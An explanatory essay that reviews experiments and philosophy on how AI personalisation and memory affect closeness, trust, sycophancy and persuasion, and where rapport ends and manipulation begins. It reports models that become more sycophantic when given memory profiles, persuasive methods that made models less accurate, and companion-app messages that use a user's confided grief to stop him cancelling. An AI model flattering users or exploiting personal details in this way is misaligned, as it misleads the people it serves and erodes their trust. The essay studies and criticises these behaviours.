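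Other students read the same answers but thought their partner was an AI. They still felt some closeness, but less than those who thought their partner was human (an average of 3.72, compared with 4.17). They also wrote shorter answers, which suggests that they put less effort into the exchange.

Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust, with a game in which students decided how much money to entrust to their partner. Nearly half of the students handed over the maximum, which left too little variation for a useful comparison, so the researchers dropped the measure and their results concern only closeness.

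Dolan describes two experiments in Italy in which Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva tested whether closeness to a chatbot depends more on what people discuss or on how it replies. In the first, 163 people chatted freely for eight minutes. Those whose chatbot was warm and empathetic felt closer to it than those whose chatbot was factual or used its default style.

In the second study, 158 people talked to a chatbot that asked either small-talk questions or deep ones and replied in either a warm or a factual style. The warm style had the larger effect on how close people felt to the chatbot. Deep questions helped only indirectly, by leading people to reveal more about themselves, which made them see the chatbot as more responsive and then feel closer to it. The chatbot knew only what people had just told it, but a sympathetic reply was apparently enough to make them feel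 understood.

These experiments are easy to confuse because they all concern people feeling close to an AI, but most didn't vary how much the AI knew about the user.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What the partner knew about the person |
|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | Personal information, along with instructions to use it subtly | Survey answers, earlier conversations or nothing |
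| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | Earlier conversations, if the AI had a memory |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Who wrote the answers, how personal the questions were, and the label "human" or "AI" | Nothing |
| Telari and colleagues | Warmth and how personal the questions were | Only what the person had just said |

Only the first two studies can show what personal knowledge adds, and both found that it added little. The romance-scam simulation fits these findings, since volunteers trusted an attentive AI even though it sometimes forgot their names.

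The topic of conversation may also matter more than what the AI remembers. In the four-week experiment, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics. Those who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which combined wanting to talk to the AI about problems between sessions and having used its information or advice. Warmth raised the same score by only 2.7 points. The difference between topics may arise partly because someone who discusses a quarrel with their sister is more likely to get advice they can use that week than someone who discusses tax policy.

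### How memory can make advice less trustworthy

Personal knowledge can also change an assistant's advice, and so affect whether the assistant deserves trust. One risk is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. To study this in real conversations, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

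The researchers then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the narrator was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the narrator was wrong. Each model was given the story alone, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile based on those conversations. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

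| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Estimated change with a memory profile | Estimated change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

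The changes are in percentage points, and the smallest may be due to chance. The increases are hard to justify as good personalisation, because the researchers had rewritten the stories so that any student could plausibly have told them, and a student's profile would rarely contain a reason for a different verdict.

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. The first-day drop in the Google DeepMind experiment may have a similar cause. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy without deleting memories, by changing how they tell a model to use them.

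Some of the increase had nothing to do with knowing the user. When the researchers added long, unrelated conversations with no facts about any student, sycophantic answers still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are also well behind today's best. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change, so memory evidently doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

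Memory can also preserve a user's mistaken belief. Suppose Ruth once told an assistant that antibiotics cure colds. Months later she asks what to do about her mother's cough, and the assistant retrieves her old remark. The assistant may then go along with a belief that Ruth didn't mention this time and may no longer hold. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, treats it as a matter of deciding whether to use a memory as evidence, as background or as a guide to the user's preferences, or to ignore it.

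*PersistBench* (2026) measured sycophancy in five models by asking each the same 200 questions with and without memories of the user. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five, to an average of about 30%. The true effect may be larger, because the AI judge could see the user's stored beliefs even when the model could not. The judge may therefore have marked some answers as sycophantic when the model had reached the same view independently.

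Agreement of this kind can win trust that the assistant hasn't earned. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreeing with users raised their trust when the model was otherwise less friendly. Warmth carries a similar risk. Kirk and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on their steered model, and its score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Both settings were more extreme than any they used in the four-week experiment.

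Users can make the same comparison as *PersistBench* by switching memory off and asking an important question again. Answers vary a little anyway, so asking more than once each way helps. If the advice is consistently less flattering without memory, the user can check whether anything the assistant remembers justifies the difference. For example, an assistant has good reason to recommend a different recipe because it remembers an allergy, but not to tell users they were right because it remembers their opinion.

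## Does using personal knowledge make AI more persuasive?

Using personal knowledge seems to make AI only slightly more persuasive, if at all. Most experiments that compared tailored arguments with generic ones from the same AI found that tailoring gave a small advantage or none. The main exception is an experiment on investment choices, in which more people changed their minds when the AI openly tied its arguments to their circumstances.

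Getting someone to click a phishing link requires only brief trust, but changing their opinion usually requires an argument, which can be good or bad regardless of who reads it.

### Three meanings of "personalised"

Researchers call an AI's message personalised for at least three reasons. Suppose a campaign uses an AI to persuade Ruth, the palm reader's client, to support a new bypass. The AI can fit its arguments to her circumstances by pointing out that ambulances would reach the hospital faster. It can fit its tone to her personality by being chatty if she is outgoing. Or it can openly mention her background by saying, for example, "since you look after your mother".

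An AI shows Ruth that it knows about her only when it mentions her background. Fitting its arguments or tone to her without doing so is silent tailoring, although she may still feel that the message suits her. An AI can also combine these methods, as in "You look after your mother, so you'll want ambulances to get through," which states a fact about Ruth and builds an argument on it. Experiments often mix the methods, so what the researchers told the AI to do matters more than the label they used.

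### Mentioning someone's background

Yazan and colleagues tested whether showing personal knowledge persuades people on a question they had no opinion about beforehand. They asked 407 people in the UK about their work or studies and their hobbies. The participants then read about Harborview, a fictional city planning automatic flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

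They then questioned an AI assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers had written its arguments in advance, and everyone got the same ones. There was no correct answer for either the experts or the assistant to give.

For half of the participants, the assistant began each explanation by naming their background and saying it would base the explanation on it. It then used analogies and terms from that field, so a keen gardener might have read a comparison with watering a greenhouse. The researchers also made half of the assistants warm by having them praise the participant's questions and use emojis. After the conversation, participants decided on the budget and rated the experts again.

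| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no mention of background | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, mentioned background | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, no mention of background | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, mentioned background | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Mentioning people's background made an assistant less persuasive, and so did warmth, but an assistant that combined the two was about as persuasive as the plain one.

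That recovery is uncertain. The assistant that combined warmth with personal mentions didn't differ significantly from the plain one, but it also didn't differ significantly from the two assistants that used only one of these cues. The significant finding was that each cue's effect depended on whether the other was present. The experiment was also a little too small to reliably detect effects of this size, and significant results from such experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect.

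Averaged across both tones, which is a safer guide, mentioning people's background reduced persuasion by 1.7 points. That difference could easily be chance, and the data make an increase of more than about three points unlikely. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that mentioning someone's job or hobby makes an AI more persuasive, though it leaves open whether it makes an AI less persuasive.

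People's decisions hardly differed between the four assistants. Of those who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI over experts even without personalisation. But people heard from the assistant after the experts, who didn't reply, and the assistant's answers ended by encouraging them to re-evaluate the budget. Nobody reconsidered without the assistant, so the experiment can't establish how much of the switching was deference to AI.

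### Why trust doesn't explain the results

Mentioning people's background did not significantly raise their trust in the assistant. Participants rated how comfortable they felt relying on it, and how honest and unbiased it seemed. Neither rating differed significantly between the four versions, and if anything the plain assistant seemed the most honest. This matches the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, where people noticed the personalisation but felt no closer to the chatbot. If people accept an assistant's arguments because they trust one that knows their background, then mentioning that background should raise trust, and people with more trust should be more persuaded. These results contradict the first prediction.

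In the second step, participants who found the assistant honest lost more confidence in the experts, but those who felt comfortable relying on it lost less, once the researchers controlled for the honesty rating. Participants gave both ratings after deciding, so the decision may have influenced their trust instead of the other way round.

Trust and reliance also diverged among people who said they were more familiar with AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". They considered the assistant less honest, yet they were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. They may have overestimated how well they could judge its arguments, or found the arguments useful without thinking highly of the assistant.

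Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons why the personal mentions might have backfired, none of which they tested. The references and analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, and irrelevant material can weaken the effect of relevant material. That can't be the full explanation, because the same extra words did no harm when the assistant was warm. A personal reference may also have seemed out of place in a neutral voice, as it might from an official who had been businesslike until then.

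### When the details bear on the decision

A later experiment, reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), got a different result. The 240 participants, all Americans with investing experience, ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data and arguments for and against buying its shares. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI, also based on GPT-5.4, and ranked the companies again.

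The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings. The researchers had assigned this ranking in advance, whatever the participant preferred, but the AI presented it as its own judgement. They varied two kinds of personalisation separately:

- **Style-based personalisation** matched the AI's manner to the participant's personality, for example by adding exclamation marks for extraverts.
- **Context-based personalisation** tied every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as their job, age, income or household, and also drew on their values.

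The context-based version counts as displaying knowledge because the AI had to name the fact. It also tailored the argument, since the AI had to connect that fact to a point about the shares.

| | No context-based personalisation | Context-based personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| **No style-based personalisation** | 27% changed their ranking | 55% changed their ranking |
| **Style-based personalisation** | 43% changed their ranking | 63% changed their ranking |

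When the AI used facts about people's lives, 59% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. Using those facts also moved people closer to the AI's ranking, and both results are unlikely to be due to chance. Matching people's style also seemed to make them reconsider more often, but that result wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Style matching didn't bring people closer to the AI's ranking either. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ruijten, which similarly found that matching a system's style to users' personalities improved their opinion of it without making it more persuasive.

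Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. The AI raised the rating of its favourite relative to its least favourite by about 27 points, whether or not it used context-based personalisation. The personal arguments may therefore have swayed close decisions between companies without making people much keener on the AI's choice.

As in the flood-barrier experiment, trust doesn't explain the effect. People who heard about their own circumstances did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent, likeable or correct. They did report that it had influenced them more (an average of 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5), so noticing the influence evidently didn't prevent it.

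The two experiments probably had different results because the AI used personal information differently. A hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, so mentioning it could only make an explanation more familiar. Income and age are relevant to investments because they affect how much someone can afford to lose and how long they can wait for a return. The investment decision was also about the participants' own preferences, while the flood budget concerned an imaginary city. Yazan and colleagues cite another experiment consistent with this, in which fitting explanations to people's own criteria for a decision increased their agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks.

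The researchers set the AI's ranking before the participant said anything, so the AI would have used the same person's age and income to argue for any of the six rankings. It might have told a 30-year-old that she had time to wait for a risky company to succeed, or that she needed a steady one because she was saving for a first home. Either argument could sound like advice based on her situation, even though her situation had no effect on the ranking.

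The experiment can't show whether displaying the facts mattered, because the AI never used them without mentioning them. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same tailored arguments and have the AI tell only one group which facts it had used.

### Tailoring arguments without saying so

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of silent tailoring. It reports two experiments run in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing view. It was meant to argue either side to people who were neutral, but because of an error, it argued the same side to all of them in the immigration experiment.

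Participants read either a generic message or one that GPT-4 had tailored using their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location and politics. The researchers told the model not to mention these details. Both groups' views shifted by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with those of people who had read or chatted about board games, and the tailored message had no clear advantage. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, so they rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

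People in two further groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which knew the same personal details. It argued directly in one group and, in the other, used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Direct argument worked about as well as a single message, and motivational interviewing was often the least effective approach.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, did find a small benefit. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100.

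The researchers personalised the models in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two also used this information in training, along with nine other facts such as age, gender and political party. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The table compares this with other changes the researchers tried.

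| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.4 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, for leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| The same, for openly available models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to offer facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a conversation instead of reading a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
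| Using a later version of GPT-4o with different training | 3.5 |

Leading models shifted opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points in the last of the three experiments, so personal information would account for at most about a twentieth of their effect. Facts mattered more. When the researchers told GPT-4o to provide information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Some of the claims were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

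These figures come from models that are well out of date. Newer ones may be better at tailoring arguments to a particular person, but they may also be better at arguing in general.

### Beating a human is not the same as beating a generic AI

The best-known evidence for personalised persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents, human and AI, received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

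GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with human opponents who had no personal information. When the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. On a simpler measure, a five-point scale of agreement, people moved about a third of a point further towards GPT-4's side than towards the human's. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22%, which could be chance, and giving the facts to human debaters had no detectable benefit.

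GPT-4 clearly beat humans with personal information and not without it. This doesn't show that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the two versions could still be close to each other. The researchers originally reported that the direct comparison between the versions was significant too. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal information increased the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase.

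The correction shows that 150 debates with each version of GPT-4 were too few to tell whether the facts gave it a large benefit or none. The study still found that GPT-4 with those facts out-argued ordinary people who had a few minutes to write and no particular expertise.

Comparisons with human persuaders can't settle whether personal knowledge makes AI more persuasive in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders, though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the 12 comparisons, from the GPT-4 debates, involved a personalised AI.

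Leaving the generic AI out of a study can mislead researchers in another way. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had people talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a US or Polish presidential election or Canada's federal election. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support by nearly four points out of 100. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

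According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin's team ran three experiments in which the AI tailored its answers to participants' stated political preferences. An analysis after the fact identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But when the team ran a fourth experiment that included people whose AI did not personalise its answers, it found no significant difference between the groups. In a well-known experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but every persuasive conversation was personalised, so we can't tell from the experiment how much personalisation contributed.

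### Why the results differ

The results differ less when every tailored AI is compared with a generic one. In that comparison, tailoring had a small benefit in the largest study, a possible benefit in the debates, no benefit in several other studies, and a clear effect on investment rankings.

Tailoring can help only if different arguments persuade different people. If half of voters respond only to an argument about cost and half only to one about fairness, a generic message about cost would reach half of them, and a tailored one could reach everybody. But if the same evidence is the most convincing for nearly everyone, a model with personal information about the reader will produce much the same argument as a model without it.

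In Argyle's study, the tailored and generic messages were worded differently but seem to have made similar arguments. When the researchers had a model summarise the main argument of each message, the summaries of the two kinds largely overlapped. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary arguments, and suspect that the personalised ones raised different issues. They didn't establish this, but it would fit the idea that personal information helps only when it changes the argument.

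The kind of personal information should therefore matter. Someone's age or ethnicity is a poor guide to what would change their mind about school uniforms. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring to such traits won't work on people who don't consider them important, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own explanations of their views, which should be among the most useful information, and still found only a small benefit.

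People with strong opinions may be harder to persuade with any argument. In the GPT-4 debates, the personalised AI clearly beat human opponents on topics where opinions tended to be weak or moderate. It didn't clearly beat them where opinions were strong, but the estimate there was still a 64% increase in the odds, with a very wide margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that personalisation worked less well on those topics. Weak opinions aren't enough to make personalisation work, since it didn't work for Harborview's flood barriers, which nobody had an opinion about.

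A "generic" AI may still know something about the person it is talking to, because people explain their views in conversation and the model can respond to them. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations averaged seven turns, so a model without a profile could learn a good deal about the person's views. In the investment experiment, every version of the AI saw the participant's ranking and reasons before it replied. Such experiments measure only what extra information adds to a model that is already adapting to the person. This can't explain why Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage from personalization, because their generic message was a single text that GPT-4 wrote without knowing anything about the reader.

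Experiments may also miss one benefit of personal knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues theorize that a message set in a familiar context persuades people mainly by getting their attention. Participants read the message because researchers pay them to. A voter scrolling through a phone can ignore it, so a personal detail might matter more there, just as it can get someone to open a phishing email.

### Does it matter more that a message seems personal?

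Personalisation has had better results in advertising research. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally improved people's attitudes and their intention to buy or act more than generic ones did. The effect seemed to depend on whether people found the advertisement relevant. Perceived intrusiveness did not explain it, even though some people react badly to very personal marketing emails.

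It is easier for an advertisement to succeed than for a political argument. An advertisement for running shoes can succeed just by reaching someone who is looking for a pair, while a tailored message about immigration has to change the mind of someone who disagrees.

The advertising result also raises the possibility that whether a message seems to fit the recipient matters more than whether it does. Researchers distinguish actual personalisation, where the sender used information about the recipient, from perceived personalisation, where the recipient thinks the sender did. A tailored message may seem generic if it doesn't mention the information it used, and a horoscope may seem personal even though its writer knows nothing about the reader. In Yazan and colleagues' study, the generic assistants never referred to participants' backgrounds, yet they scored 3.9 out of 7 when participants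 rated whether the assistant had used that information.

Perceived personalisation isn't enough to persuade people. When the AI mentioned people's backgrounds, their ratings of how personal it was rose from 3.9 to 5.6 in the flood-barrier experiment and from 3.4 to 5.6 in the investment experiment. People noticed the personalisation about equally well in both, but it made the AI more persuasive only in the investment experiment. Relevance, the factor Yeo and colleagues found to matter, could explain the difference. However, people may call a message relevant because it has already persuaded them, so the link between relevance and persuasion doesn't prove that relevance was the cause.

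People's own sense of being persuaded is also unreliable. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eder and colleagues in which people rated an AI that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although it changed their opinions least. They also cite work by Matz and colleagues in which a message persuaded people even though they had been told that an AI wrote it to suit their personality.

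To separate the effects of real and apparent personalisation, researchers would have to vary both. They could give some people a tailored message and others a generic one, then tell half of each group that the message was written for them and the other half that everyone gets the same text. Decades ago, C. R. Snyder varied only what people were led to believe. He gave them stock personality sketches, which they rated as more accurate if they thought the sketches were personal. But he measured whether people believed a description of themselves, and thinking a message is personal may not make an argument about taxes or shares more convincing.

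Limiting the personal information that AI systems can use would help protect people if tailoring itself makes messages more persuasive. It would help much less if people only need to believe that a message was tailored to them, because anyone can claim to have tailored a message.

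## Where is the line between rapport and exploitation?

The line depends mainly on what a speaker uses personal knowledge for, and much less on whether they mention it. Rapport is ease and mutual understanding that a person would still accept after learning how it arose, such as when a nurse remembers that her patient fears needles. Exploitative familiarity is apparent closeness that someone uses to get a person to accept what they would otherwise rightly refuse. A caller who cites a man's £64 garage payment to gain access to his savings has no rapport with him, even if she knows his spending well.

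Those two cases are easy to judge because the caller is a thief. Suppose a man subscribes to a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. When he tries to cancel, it replies, "You told me how empty the evenings were after Anna left. Are you sure you want to be without me too?" He did say that, the message doesn't lie about the breakup, and he can see every word of it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, and most rules written for AI don't clearly cover it.

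### Why it can be right to mention what you know

Mentioning a known personal detail saves people from having to explain it again. A patient who sees a new nurse at each visit has to describe her fear of needles every time, and one day she may be too embarrassed to mention it. A widower who asks an AI assistant for recipes shouldn't have to tell it every week that he now cooks for one.

Advice also gets better when it fits the person. A 58-year-old with debts and a debt-free 25-year-old need different answers to the same question about pensions. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which covers robots that adapt to their users, reports clear benefits in healthcare, education and hospitality. It also warns that people may take a robot's personalised behaviour as a sign that it cares, which can build trust but make them easier to influence.

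The best argument for an assistant showing what it knows about a user, though, is that it might otherwise use that knowledge without telling her. For example, she may never find out that it is steering her towards cheaper hotels because it once inferred that she was short of money. A rule against mentioning personal details would leave her worse off if the assistant kept using them.

In experiments, being remembered by an AI did little to make people feel closer to it, so anyone who objects to an AI showing what it knows about someone has to explain what is wrong with a particular use of that knowledge.

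### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including charm, nagging and guilt trips. None of the definitions it reviews easily covers all ten.

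*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation in which secrecy is essential. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. People who discover it feel played because they acted for reasons they couldn't see.

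This explains what is wrong with some silent tailoring. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal Facebook documents, the company could tell when teenagers felt stressed, useless or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. An advertiser who did could show a girl a make-up advertisement when she felt at her worst, and she would not know that her mood was the reason she saw it.

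When someone displays personal knowledge, the listener can notice the detail without seeing how it influences them. The man on the phone hears about the garage payment but doesn't realise that the caller mentioned it to stop him wondering who she was. In the investment experiment, people heard the AI mention their age or income but didn't know that the researchers had chosen its recommendation before they said anything. The influence was hidden in both cases, so the definition still covers them.

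It has more trouble when nothing is hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects cases of open manipulation. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. The daughter may know what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In Klenk's own example, a woman approaching thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why advertisers have picked her and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her plans.

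Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. This is true of a customer who recognises a salesman's flattery and laughs at it. But the father has nothing to hide, and understanding what he is doing doesn't protect his daughter.

Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, make a similar point about chatbots. Their report, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), classifies designs that lead users to act against their own interests, and lists the exploitation of data and memory as its first category. The researchers identified 37 such patterns, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. They argue that these patterns can work even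 on people who know they are talking to an AI, because a sense of rapport still affects them. In one overt example, an app called Cute AI displays a plea not to leave and gives users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden to count, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether a car salesman manipulates his customers would then depend on how alert they are. We would also be tempted to train customers to notice instead of restraining the salesman. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they treat the attempt to hide as central and so can still blame the salesman for trying.

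### Faulty beliefs and feelings

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. On this account, manipulation doesn't have to be secret.

On this account, the fraudulent caller manipulates the man by giving him a false belief about who she is. The nurse doesn't manipulate her patient, because lying down will help and the patient is right to feel relieved. The father manipulates his daughter if New York is reasonably safe and her guilt is out of proportion.

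The companion app might make its user feel guilty about abandoning it, even if it gives him no false beliefs about his breakup. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that today's generative AI has no consciousness, intentions or accountability and so can't be a true friend. If that is right, his guilt is misplaced. The message may also draw his attention to his lonely evenings when he should be asking whether the app has improved them. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The app could mention the night it cheered him up and leave out the ten nights when he stayed up talking to it and was late for work the next day.

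The line is hard to draw because it is unclear whose standards apply. Some philosophers say that manipulators must regard the belief or feeling they induce as faulty, while others say that it must actually be faulty. If the app's designer sincerely believes that lonely people should keep their subscriptions, then on the first view he isn't manipulating anyone. On the second view, somebody has to judge how much a user's loneliness should weigh in the decision to cancel, and the user and the company will probably disagree.

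Nagging and emotional blackmail pose another problem, because they can work without changing what someone believes or feels about the choice itself. Noggle extended his account in 2025 to include them, arguing that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. The man would be doing this if he still thought he should cancel but pressed "stay" to end an awkward conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether manipulative pressure always works this way.

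### Indifference to a person's reasons

By Klenk's own definition, someone manipulates a person if they want the person to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness. In the later *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls it indifference.

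One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the speaker would have used the same method even if it didn't help the listener judge whether to agree. The nurse mentions needles because the patient's fear is a reason to lie down, and she wouldn't mention them to a patient who wasn't afraid. But suppose the app's owners tested several messages and found that mentioning a breakup keeps more subscribers than mentioning a favourite film. They would have used the film if it had worked better, and they never considered whether the man has any reason to stay.

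This makes the account useful for AI, because we can ask what developers selected a language model's messages for without settling whether the model has intentions. If they rewarded only messages that stopped people from cancelling, they did so regardless of whether the messages gave users good reasons to stay, though some may have.

Klenk accepts that his definition of manipulation covers a lot of harmless behaviour. It includes parents who distract a toddler from a plug socket, which he suspects is often fine. The definition therefore can't be used to tell when manipulation is wrong. It is also hard for users to apply, since they see the message but not the tests behind it.

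The table applies the three accounts to cases in which the speaker uses something personal.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty belief or feeling | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse suggests lying down | No | No | No |
| An advertiser secretly targets an insecure teenager | Yes | Yes, if it makes her feel worse about herself than she should | Yes, if the advertiser cares only about sales |
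| The father tells his daughter he will be sick with fear | No | Yes, if her guilt is excessive | Yes, according to Klenk |
| The AI uses someone's age to argue for a preset investment ranking | Yes, because the preset ranking is hidden | Yes, if the person thinks the ranking came from their situation | Yes, because it would have argued for any ranking |
| The companion app mentions the breakup | Only if the company hides its purpose | Perhaps | Yes, if the company chose the message only because it keeps subscribers |

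Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so it takes experiments to find out whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This is a good reason not to claim the man was helpless. He could have pressed "cancel" again, but the company may still have treated him badly by using his breakup to make that harder.

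### Information that leaves its setting

A person can also object to the use of a fact about them before anyone tries to influence them with it. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains this objection by defining privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists what those norms depend on: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the rule that governs passing it on.

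The nurse follows the norms of a clinic when she mentions the patient's fear of needles to the colleague who will take the next blood sample. She would break them by telling a company that sells courses for anxious people, even though only the receiver has changed.

Contextual integrity can explain a kind of discomfort that two simpler views of privacy, also discussed by Register and colleagues, seem to miss. One view treats privacy as a limit on who can get at someone's information, and the other as the person's control over it. Suppose a new father posts a photograph of his baby on a public page, and a car dealer then brings up the baby to sell him a car. The father seems to have no complaint under either view, because he chose to let anyone see the photograph. Contextual integrity can explain his discomfort, since he shared the picture as news for friends and the dealer used it to make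 a sale.

AI assistants make these norms harder to follow because people use the same one in many settings. Someone might tell it about a rash, have it draft a complaint to an employer and ask for help with a quarrel between sisters. People expect a doctor, a secretary and a friend to follow different rules about what they repeat. According to 404 Media, when CDT's researchers asked a Meta chatbot to promise not to tell anyone what they said, it answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." A friend might make that promise, but a company could receive everything the researchers told the chatbot.

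One objection is that new settings have no settled norms. Clinics have had generations to work out what nurses may repeat, but there is no agreement on what a companion app may do with what a user tells it about a breakup. Old norms can also be worse than new ones. Suppose an assistant learns about a user's allergy from a chat about recipes and later warns them about an ingredient in a medicine. That moves health information from one setting to another, and most people would be glad of it. Nissenbaum's method allows for this because it has two steps: identifying departures from the norms, then judging whether they serve the purposes of the setting and other values, such as the person's own interests.

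The harder problem is that information can flow properly and still do harm. The man told the app about Anna, and the app repeated it only to him, so no outsider learned anything. Under the theory, an objection has to rest on the purpose of the setting. He confided in the app for comfort, and the company used what he said to keep him paying.

### The fake friend dilemma

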